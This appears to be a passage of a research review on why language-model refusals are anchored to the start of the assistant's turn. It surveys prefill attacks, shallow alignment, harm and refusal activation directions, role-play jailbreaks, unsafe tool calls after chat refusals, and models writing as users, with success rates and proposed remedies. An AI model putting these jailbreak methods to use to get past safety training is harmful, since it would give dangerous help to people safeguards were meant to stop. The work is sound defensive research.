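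For this reason, nobody can recover the single-attempt rate by inverting the formula. Struppek and colleagues publish no single-attempt rates, even in their detailed appendices, but their figures set limits. The best strategy against Qwen 3 32B worked on 146 of the 179 requests. Each of those 146 had between one and five successful variants, so between 146 and 730 of the 895 answers succeeded. The single-attempt rate for that strategy is therefore between 16% and 82%, and at the lower end the model would be resisting about five times out of six.

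The limits are tighter for weak prefills. Across the six recent models, a short generic expression of agreement worked on an average of 19.6% of requests, given five tries. Its success rate on a single try was therefore between about 4% and 19.6%, so at least four out of five answers gave no substantial harmful help. Not all of these were reversals, since a model can comply too vaguely to score 0.8. Still, anyone who tried a few such prefills would probably conclude that assistants often reverse course.

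In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) directly measured refusals after single prefills, though they used a harsher kind. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers, cut these off after a set number of tokens and had other models continue them. Refusal rates fell from about 100% with no prefill to below 10% after 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than the open-weight models, but still less than 25% of the time at 100 tokens.

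Zhang and colleagues searched only the next 50 tokens for refusals, by matching phrases such as "I cannot". This would miss refusals that came later or were worded differently, so their figures probably understate how often models recover. Even so, the gap between these results and those for short agreement is large. Models often turn back after merely agreeing to help, but seldom do so within a few sentences when they are already some way into a harmful answer.

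This somewhat weakens the contrast in the Qwen trial, because the published user-turn prefill was already about twenty tokens into a violent plan. The model might not have turned back very often from an equally committed assistant-turn prefill either. Assistant-turn reversal rates range from almost zero to well over half depending on the prefill. The size of the difference in the trial is unknown and the prefills may not have matched, so the trial can't show how much the role itself matters.

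### Turning back when nothing is dangerous

Some reversals in the assistant's turn may happen because the model notices that somebody has tampered with its earlier output, rather than because of safety training. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such tampering. A refusal to continue a harmful prefill doesn't show this, since the model may be reacting to the harm. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore used questions with nothing at stake, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters.

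They started with 1,527 such questions and asked each one in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for the other option. This text was either a passage of unfinished reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply (not strictly a prefill), after which the user asked for a final choice.

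The study measures resistance and detection. A model resists if its response ends up somewhere other than where the inserted text was heading, as judged by another model. To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier output had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were placed. It never flagged its own text as inserted. The researchers summarise detection as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions a model catches and the share of genuine text it correctly identifies as its own, so guessing gives 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the inserted text was reasoning. In that condition it resisted the insertion, returning to its usual answer, 48.6% of the time, even though the preference was only about video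 games.

The model turned back less often when the insertion was the start of its answer, which is the closest match to an ordinary assistant-turn prefill. In 28% of these cases it recognised the tampering but went along with the inserted preference, and in 12% it turned back without recognising the tampering. Since it detected no more than 35% of insertions of any kind, it must have turned back in between 12% and about 19% of these cases overall. This fits the evidence that commitment makes turning back harder, because the answer openings committed to a position in their first sentence, while the inserted reasoning was written to sound undecided.

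Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all eight models, places of insertion and directions of argument. When another model rewrote the inserted text in its own style, Claude models became much better at detecting it, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended instead on whether the text argued against the model's usual preference, which multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32 for Opus 4.5 and by at least 6.5 for the other models. Models mostly seem to turn back because the answer is not one they would normally give, whether or not they can tell that somebody else started it.

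Detection also depends a lot on how the model is asked. Under the most favourable prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. When the researchers simply asked models to continue conversations containing replaced assistant messages, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement. In transcripts where the earlier assistant messages described serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 disowned the messages 88% of the time. That last figure is hard to interpret because there were no transcripts of Opus 4.5's own misconduct for comparison. The model might have recognised that it hadn't written the messages, or it might disown anything that bad.

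The same ambiguity affects reversals after dangerous prefills. A safety-trained assistant usually refuses dangerous requests, so a reversal doesn't show whether the model is returning to its usual answer or avoiding harm. Telling these apart would require a matched set of harmless prefills that contradict the model's settled answers just as sharply. If the model turned back from those as often as from the dangerous ones, harmlessness wouldn't be needed to explain the reversals.

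The user's turn may lack this second source of reversals. An assistant has fairly stable preferences, which is why 652 questions survived the filter for Opus 4.5. A user could be anybody, and little besides the prefill indicates what this one would normally say. So even if safety training had made a model equally averse to harm in both roles, it could turn back more often as the assistant, because the assistant has a usual answer to return to.

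## Why refusal is tied to the start of the assistant's turn

A model refuses to continue a dangerous text only if its activations register that the text is harmful and this changes what it writes next. Safety training seems to connect these two steps mainly at the point where the assistant starts to answer, which a model still writing the user's message hasn't reached. Qwen 3 32B could therefore have continued a violent plan even while its activations registered the violence. In the studies behind this explanation, though, the models wrote as the assistant, so applying it to the user's turn is an extrapolation.

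### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They called this shallow safety alignment.

Their main evidence compares chat models with the base models they came from, one token at a time. To measure how far the two models' predictions differ, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

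$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P$ is the chat model's distribution over the next token, $Q$ is the base model's, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It grows when the chat model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Take the bookshop chatbot that declines to name the murderer in 95 answers out of 100. Suppose that its base model would decline in only 10, and treat declining and answering as single tokens. With natural logarithms, the divergence at the start of the answer is

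$$0.95 \log \frac{0.95}{0.10} + 0.05 \log \frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 2.0$$

After the prefill "The murderer is", the chatbot gives the name 80% of the time. If the base model would do so 97% of the time, the divergence at that point is only about 0.2. Training has changed the chatbot's first choice much more than its later one.

Qi and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. They had a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions. Then they ran each answer through the chat model and its base model, and calculated the divergence at every position given all the text before it. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next tokens much as the base model did.

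One reason is that a few words of refusal are enough to make even a base model look safe. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the same words cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The text that base models are trained on includes many refusals, and people who start by declining seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore score nearly as well as possible by making those opening words likely.

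The usual training methods do little to push it further. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would write there. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$, its probability is

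$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product down to zero by bringing the first factor down to zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. A prefill then supplies $h_1$ and leaves only the second factor. In the chat version of Llama 2, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer produced harmful output 42% of the time, and prefilling 40 tokens raised this only to 57%. The first few tokens did most of the damage.

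Researchers could make the same comparison on the user's turn by running a dangerous user message through a chat model and its base model and calculating the divergence at each token. If safety training had not affected the user's turn, the divergence should be no higher than on a harmless message of the same style. The harmless message is a needed control because post-training might change how a model predicts users in general, for example by making the predicted users more polite. This test would take less work than the sampling test because it requires no sampling or scoring of continuations, and it would detect effects too small to produce a visible reversal. No published study appears to have done it.

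### Training on answers that recover

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the training deeper. They put together 256 sets of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. In each one they cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and trained the chat version of Llama 2 to give the refusal from there, minimising

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

where $r$ is the refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which is an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is strange. A numbered list of instructions breaks off in the middle of a step and an apology follows, with nothing to link them. Neither people nor models would normally write this, which is why ordinary training data doesn't cover the situation. The researchers mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers, so that it would keep its usual behaviour.

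After this training, the success rate of five-token prefills fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of 40-token prefills fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also diverged more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers, as one would expect if the training had affected them. In a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later work found limits to this. When Zhang and colleagues gave 500-token prefills to a version of Gemma 2 9B with the same kind of recovery training, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary chat model. The trained model still continued roughly half of the harmful answers, and fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions reduced its refusal rate after 100-token prefills from 90% to 10%.

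### Registering harm without refusing

The KL analysis measures a model's predictions, and it doesn't show whether the model internally represents the harm in the text it continues. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the activations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes at each token. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template text that follows it, just before the answer begins.

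Activations at the end of the instruction reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template reflected whether the model was about to refuse. The difference showed when the model made a mistake, by accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. When it accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had also accepted.

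Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these patterns affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a direction to its activations. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the direction computed at the end of the instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction, computed at the end of the template, mostly left it at "No".

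In the comments on the researchers' forum summary, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. The usual refusal words make little sense in the user's turn, since a user who decides against a plan doesn't say "I can't help with that". So even if a refusal signal were active while the model wrote as the user, it isn't clear which words it would make more likely.

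The harm signal can also return after a model has begun to comply. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Some attacks reworded the request so that the harm signal was low by the end of the prompt, but it returned strongly while the model wrote the harmful answer. The refusal signal also returned strongly, but too late to change the course of the answer. In attacks that disguised the request as a programming task, both signals stayed fairly weak. So, at least for the reworded requests, a model can keep writing harmful text even when its activations distinguish that text from harmless text.

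*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a forum post about the open OLMo models, reports that a simple classifier can separate harmful from harmless prompts very well using activations from near the beginning of training, when the model has learned almost nothing. The post explains that a few telltale words may be enough for this. Separating the two kinds of text therefore doesn't show that the model represents harm in any richer sense. Zhao and colleagues' steering result is better evidence that it does, because steering changed the model's answer to a question about harm.

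It is also uncertain how well these results apply to an unfinished message. Zhao and colleagues examined positions near the end of the prompt and found the pattern that follows harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction. The published Qwen prefill stops mid-sentence, where the harm signal in the activations may be weaker or take a different form. The model might therefore have continued partly because the first step failed as well as the second.

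### The tokens before the answer

Zhao and colleagues chose their two positions because they had found that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when they removed the template text after the instruction. This is close to a user-turn prefill, except that the open turn contains a finished request. Refusal counts don't show whether the models then continued writing as the user or began to answer.

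Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that this dependence is widespread. They hypothesised that chat models' safety decisions depend mainly on information in the template region between the instruction and the answer, and they found this pattern in a variety of models. They call it template-anchored safety alignment and argue that it makes some models vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also report that detaching the safety mechanism from the template looks promising as a defence.

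If refusal forms in the template region, inserting that region again partway through an answer should make the model refuse there too. Any-Depth Alignment, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does this without retraining the model. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds the assistant's header to the end of the unfinished answer in the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

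Inserting the assistant header worked well on most of the models that already refused reliably. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases, up from almost none. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95% with prefills of the same length. A classifier that read the activations at the inserted header distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, much better than one that read the last token of the answer. Even the single word "assistant" from the header gave a far clearer signal than a line break.

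(Chua and colleagues did find a harm signal in the answer's own tokens, but they averaged over the first 32. Averaging may bring out a signal that is hard to read from any single token.)

The result doesn't fully separate template anchoring from shallow alignment. A new header also gives the model a new first token, where shallow alignment would make refusals likely anyway. On the same Gemma model and prefills, asking whether the previous response was harmful did slightly better than inserting the header, with rates of 95% to 99%. Both methods have the model start a new response. The classifier's results are better evidence that the header has a special role, since they don't depend on the model writing anything after it.

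Software that generates user messages could check for dangerous content by inserting the assistant's header partway through a message, since the assistant would probably refuse a dangerous one. But the refusal would occur in the assistant's turn and wouldn't make the model less likely to continue the message when writing as the user.

### Role-play

The header alone doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied prompts that keep the header and the harmful request but surround the request with a persona, a scenario and instructions. They wrote four of these wrappers, including a military intelligence setting and a historical case analysis, and tested them on four open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models refused between 41% and 99% of plain requests but, averaged over the wrappers, between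 0% and 10% of wrapped ones.

To see what changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Let $r$ be the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and $\delta$ the same difference with role-play. They then calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

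A score of 1 means that the contrast keeps its full strength along its original direction during role-play, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. One score covers the tokens of the request, and another covers the template tokens that introduce the answer. The table gives the ranges for later layers in the three models that had enough cases of both outcomes.

| Effect of role-play on refusal | Score at the assistant's start |
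|---|---|
| Refusal disappeared | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal survived | 0.26–0.30 |

When refusal disappeared, the score at the request was still 0.75 to 0.80. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but little of that difference remained where the answer began. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation.

The second row of the table shows that even when a model kept refusing, the contrast at the start of the assistant's turn was less than a third of its normal strength. Most of the weakening therefore accompanies role-play whether or not the model refuses, and only the smaller difference between the two rows distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones.

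Further experiments show that activations at the start of the assistant's turn influence refusal. Adding the missing contrast back restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases where role-play had removed it. Removing the contrast from plain requests stopped the models refusing in up to 97% of cases. The researchers built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the highest figures probably overstate the effect. Later tests used separate requests. In one, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in Llama 3.1 8B with the output from a prompt without the scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points.

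None of this establishes that a signal travels from the request to the assistant's start and gets lost on the way. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the attenuation as a pattern across positions and say they haven't identified a transfer mechanism. Some of their edits also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edits partly push toward refusal in general. In models other than Gemma, the plain requests also came with a system message about being a helpful assistant, which the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma, whose template doesn't allow system messages, showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the assistant's start.

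In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward a compliant persona, and its refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers only partly restored refusal. Whether a model refuses seems to depend on which character it is writing, and a user who wants help with a dangerous plan would ask for it rather than refuse.

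The user-turn test changes the character and removes the assistant's header, so it can't show which matters more. Another test could separate them by keeping the header and having the assistant write the same dangerous user's message as role-play, starting from the same prefill. If reversals were just as rare there, the character would probably be the main cause.

### Refusals that don't carry over to tool calls

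Many chat models can also use tools, by writing structured commands that make other software send money or look up a patient's record, for example. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse to carry it out with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and two versions with tools available, one of which added pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it left out a required authorisation. These are the results without the added pressure.

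| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's figure is low because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system message helped, but Qwen 3 14B still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

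A tool call comes after the assistant's header, just as a chat reply does, so a missing header can't explain this failure. The failure suggests that refusal also depends on the kind of text the model is about to write. That would fit the shallow-alignment account if models have mostly learned to start a reply with words of refusal, since a tool call starts with something else. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. Some of the gap may also come from the wording, because their tool prompts named specific tools and their chat prompts didn't.

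The activations provide similar but incomplete evidence. In four of the five models, the refusal signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls. Gupta and colleagues then reset the signal to its value from the matching chat prompt. In four models, this prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls. In Gemma it prevented 90%, although Gemma had made few unsafe calls. Most of the reduction came from the models no longer calling any tool, and the calls they still made were mostly unsafe.

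In Qwen and Gemma, removing the supposed refusal direction made the models refuse more often in chat, when it should have made them refuse less if that direction produced refusal. A single refusal signal is probably too simple an explanation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to assist a crime or declining a task the model can't perform. Each set gave a different direction, but steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal. They took most of their measurements just before the assistant's answer, so their results don't show whether anything similar exists in the user's turn.

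### Remedies that might reach the user's turn

None of these studies tested a remedy on text that a model writes as the user. Their prefill tests all used the assistant's turn, so predicting which remedies would also work in the user's turn takes some guesswork.

Recovery training would be easy to adapt to the user's turn. The training text would be a dangerous user message in which the user changes their mind after $k$ tokens. Developers would have to count those user tokens in the loss instead of masking them. Judging by the results for assistants, this would probably produce many more reversals, at least after fairly short prefills. It would also make the model worse at predicting real users, which matters to anyone who uses a model to simulate attackers when testing another system.

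A more interesting experiment would give a model the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used, which takes place entirely in the assistant's turn, and run the user-turn test before and after. If the model reversed more often afterwards, it would have learned something about abandoning harmful text in general. With only 256 harmful examples, this would be a small job.

Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, trains a model so that the harm signal and the refusal signal rise together. It cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen 2.5 7B, without making the models refuse more harmless requests on average. HARC strengthens the harm signal at the last token of the user's instruction, but strengthens the refusal signal only in the template text after the instruction and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. Its design therefore does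 not directly train the model to stop in the middle of a user's message. Chua and colleagues also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

Another approach is to train a safe character instead of a habit of refusing. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, had a language model invent a kind and honest person and answer personality and values questionnaires as that person. They turned the answers into everyday scenarios, added a small number of refusals and trained other models on the result. For comparison, they trained the same models on a similar amount of ordinary conversation with refusals to the same harmful questions. They tested the models by starting each answer to a harmful request with a generic phrase of agreement. The table gives the average share of harmful answers across three sets of requests.

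| Model before this training | No further training | Ordinary refusals | Safe character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 70% | 43% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 76% | 65% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | 23% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen 3 4B, chat | 2% | 7% | 2% |

The safe character worked much better than ordinary refusals when the researchers started from these base models. It was less useful for models that already had safety training, and it made the Qwen 2.5 chat model worse. Since most models in use are chat models, the gains from base models may be a better guide to doing safety training from the start than to repairing it later.

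Pang and colleagues trained the models to answer as a good person, but the users in their data only ask the questions, so it is hard to guess how this training would affect the user's turn. If models keep the two characters separate, improving the assistant would not change how they write the user. If good character spreads to whatever a model writes, this method might affect the user's turn more easily than refusal training does, because a decent person can abandon a violent plan in either role, while "I can't help with that" is something an assistant says.

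Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data is the only remedy here that wouldn't depend on roles. A model that never learned how to make a certain weapon can't explain it as the assistant, as the user or in a tool call. *RSafe* (2025), a paper about safety classifiers, mentions in passing that filtering web data is the usual safety measure during pretraining.

Filtering would mostly reduce usable detail and do much less to keep the model from expressing harmful aims. The Qwen transcript consists largely of questions, and a model needs little technical knowledge to write as someone who wants to hurt people and asks how. After filtering, such a model might continue dangerous messages as often as before but get the details wrong. Filtering might also weaken some of the other remedies. Chua and colleagues point out that their method amplifies a harm signal the model already has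 and can't create one. A model trained on nothing about a danger might have a weaker signal to amplify, although it would also have less dangerous information to reveal.

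## What open-weight models write when given the user's turn

Gemma 4 31B had trouble writing as a user even on harmless messages, so a model's failure to continue a dangerous one isn't necessarily restraint. How well chat models write ordinary user messages depends largely on how the turn starts. Given an empty turn at the start of a conversation, they produce huge numbers of plausible questions. But most of them usually fail when they have to write the user's reaction to an answer they have just given.

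### Starting from an empty turn

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 chat models only the header of a user turn. Each model wrote a user's opening question and ended the turn, and the researchers then had the same model answer it. They collected 4 million question-and-answer pairs this way for training other models. The questions were good enough that a Llama 3 base model trained on a selection of the pairs beat Meta's chat version on AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark.

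The method works even on models whose developers masked the user's words in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models keep an implicit memory of the questions they saw, but leave this for later research. Much of the ability may also come from pre-training, since a base model can already write either side of a dialogue.

Xu and colleagues also collected more than half a million conversations from Gemma 2 27B, so an earlier Gemma could write as a user. Gemma 4's trouble doing so probably comes from something newer in Google's training or from the settings of the informal trial.

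Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, flagged less than 1% of the Llama 3 conversations, mostly for specialised advice, such as medical or legal. In the smaller model's set, it flagged 0.001% for violent crime and 0.038% for indiscriminate weapons. The weapons figure would be about 1,100 of 3 million conversations.

These low figures don't show that safety training affects what a model writes in the user's turn. Most people ask chatbots ordinary things, so a model writing as the user seldom opens with a dangerous plan. Harmful messages would be rare even if the model finished every one it started. The user-turn test supplies the harmful opening and measures only what the model writes next. Xu and colleagues also didn't sample questions from the base models for comparison, so their data can't show whether safety training lowered the rate.

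### Reacting to an answer

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) gave a model a question, let it answer, then added a new user header and had the same model write the user's next message. They tested 11 open-weight models: eight sizes of Qwen 3.5, two sizes of GPT-OSS, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7. The questions came from five benchmarks covering school mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following.

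A user turn counted as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something specific in the conversation. In one of GLM-4.7's successes, the model had written two cover letters and then, writing as the user, complained that the concise version was too long.

A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, made these decisions. It agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of a sample. Most user turns were failures, so two judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

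$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which must have been about 65%. This gives a kappa of 0.73, which is good. The judge also labelled the kind of failure, but those labels matched the annotators' only 58.5% of the time.

The results depend heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

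$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this leaves the probabilities unchanged. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. The table shows results for some of the models on 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Genuine follow-ups, $T = 0$ | Genuine follow-ups, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
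| Qwen 3.5 9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Being good at mathematics doesn't make a model good at writing as the user. The smallest Qwen model gets most of the problems wrong but still writes more follow-ups at $T = 1$ than a model 150 times its size. Follow-up rates were higher on some other benchmarks. Both GPT-OSS models wrote follow-ups to 17% to 21% of the hardest science questions at $T = 0$, and the smaller one reached 47% at $T = 1$.

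Temperature 0 makes the model more likely to repeat the question in this test, because there are many ways to react to an answer but only one way to repeat the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next user message has a 30% chance of starting with the first word of the original question, and that the other 70% is spread over fifty words with no more than 5% each. At $T = 0$ the model starts repeating the question every time, and after copying a few words it almost always copies the rest. At $T = 1$ it starts some other way 70% of the time. Temperature can't fully explain the failures, though, since most user turns were failures even at $T = 1$.

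### How each family fails

Each family had its own way of failing. The table pools all five benchmarks at $T = 0$.

| What the user turn contained | Qwen 3.5 | GPT-OSS | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier prompt again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer again | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning, as if preparing an answer | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A few characters or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
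| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The Qwen figure is probably the most reliable, because Shekkizhar and colleagues checked for exact copies before using the judge. Qwen 3.5 27B repeated the mathematics prompt word for word nearly every time. GLM-4.7 often began the user's turn by announcing a thinking process and then analysed the request it had already answered.

GPT-OSS often began the user's turn with the marker that opens its private reasoning, then checked whether its own answer followed the required format. One turn that the judge accepted as a genuine follow-up starts with the same marker and works through the geometry of a molecule. It meets the definition because it takes up a point that the answer left open, but no ordinary user writes like that. The GPT-OSS follow-up rates therefore overstate how well these models imitate users.

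An empty message may sometimes be a reasonable prediction, because a user whose maths problem has just been solved correctly has little left to say. The researchers therefore cut off the end of the answer to give the user a reason to reply. On the maths problems, this raised the rate of genuine follow-ups from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for GPT-OSS 120B. GLM-4.7 would write, for example, a short request to finish the answer. Qwen 3.5 27B stayed at 0% and kept repeating the prompt.

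Models wrote follow-ups more often for conversations that real people had continued. Qwen 3.5 2B produced almost none on the benchmarks but produced them in 37% of a set of health conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the benchmark failures may partly reflect training on single questions and answers, which would teach a model to expect a new question after a user header.

They also trained that 2B model further on about 5,000 examples of collaborative conversation. The loss counted only the assistant's words, yet the model's rate of genuine follow-ups as the user rose from 1% to 48% on one instruction-following benchmark. This shows rather directly that training on the assistant's text can change the user's, which the gradient formula allows but doesn't guarantee. But the trait that carried over was engagement with the conversation, and harmlessness may not behave the same way. The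 training also lowered the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 63% to 40%. A reinforcement-learning version kept the accuracy but raised the follow-up rate to only 10%.

### What a prefill changes

A model that fails this test may still do well with a prefilled user turn, because the first few words determine most of the failures. A prefill rules out the usual openings, as with the bookshop chatbot. For example, if an answer about pruning roses is followed by the prefill "Thanks, but my rose is", the model can't start by repeating the question or the answer, so it will probably finish the sentence as a gardener would.

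Qwen 3.5's near-zero scores therefore don't discredit the trial on Qwen 3 32B, an older model that could keep writing in a user's voice once a prefill had started it. The user turn in that trial was also the first in its conversation, so the model had no earlier question to repeat or answer to copy.

The prefill fixes only the beginning of the message, so a model can still switch to another role later in it. Failures at the start of a turn suggest which role that might be. If they switched, GPT-OSS would probably start checking an answer and GLM-4.7 would probably start planning one, and a reader could mistake either for a user having second thoughts.

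### Models trained to write as users

Some researchers want good simulated users so they can test assistants without recruiting people. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained Llama 3 base models for this purpose on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. The models learned to write the user's first message from that summary, then each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and finally a special token for leaving. In effect, the training loss covered the user's words instead of the assistant's, the reverse of usual chat training.

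Naous and colleagues compared these models with ordinary chat models instructed to play a user. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real person who wanted to know wouldn't supply it. The table shows how often each model stayed in the user's role by not answering, and its average score from a detector of AI-written text, where 100% means certainly human-written.

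| Simulated user | Stayed in the user's role | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 78% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 63% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 3.3% |
| UserLM-8b, trained as a user | 94% | 80% |
| Real users | – | 90% |

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, the larger model in both pairs was worse at staying in the user's role, which supports the abstract's conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users. But across the paper's six measures, each larger model did better than its smaller relative on three and worse on three, sometimes by tiny margins. A safer reading is that making a model a better assistant doesn't reliably make it a better simulated user, and can make it more likely to start answering questions when it should be asking them.

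Starting from a base model also worked better than starting from a chat model. Chat models given the same training to write as users predicted real users less well, and the detector rated their text much less human (57% against 80% for the 8B models). Post-training as an assistant evidently leaves habits that training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations doesn't fully remove. UserLM-8b sometimes repeated an earlier message word for word, and in simulations the researchers filtered out such repeats along with overlong messages.

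The chat models in this comparison were instructed to play a user, not given an open user turn to continue. GPT-4o, at least, would have written its text after the assistant's header. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that most of the models it tested kept to the user's role better when the researchers swapped the labels, so that the simulated user wrote in the assistant's turn and the real assistant's replies appeared as the user's. Post-training may have taught these models to follow instructions mainly in the assistant's turn, which would explain this. Gemma 3 was an exception and played users well without the swap.

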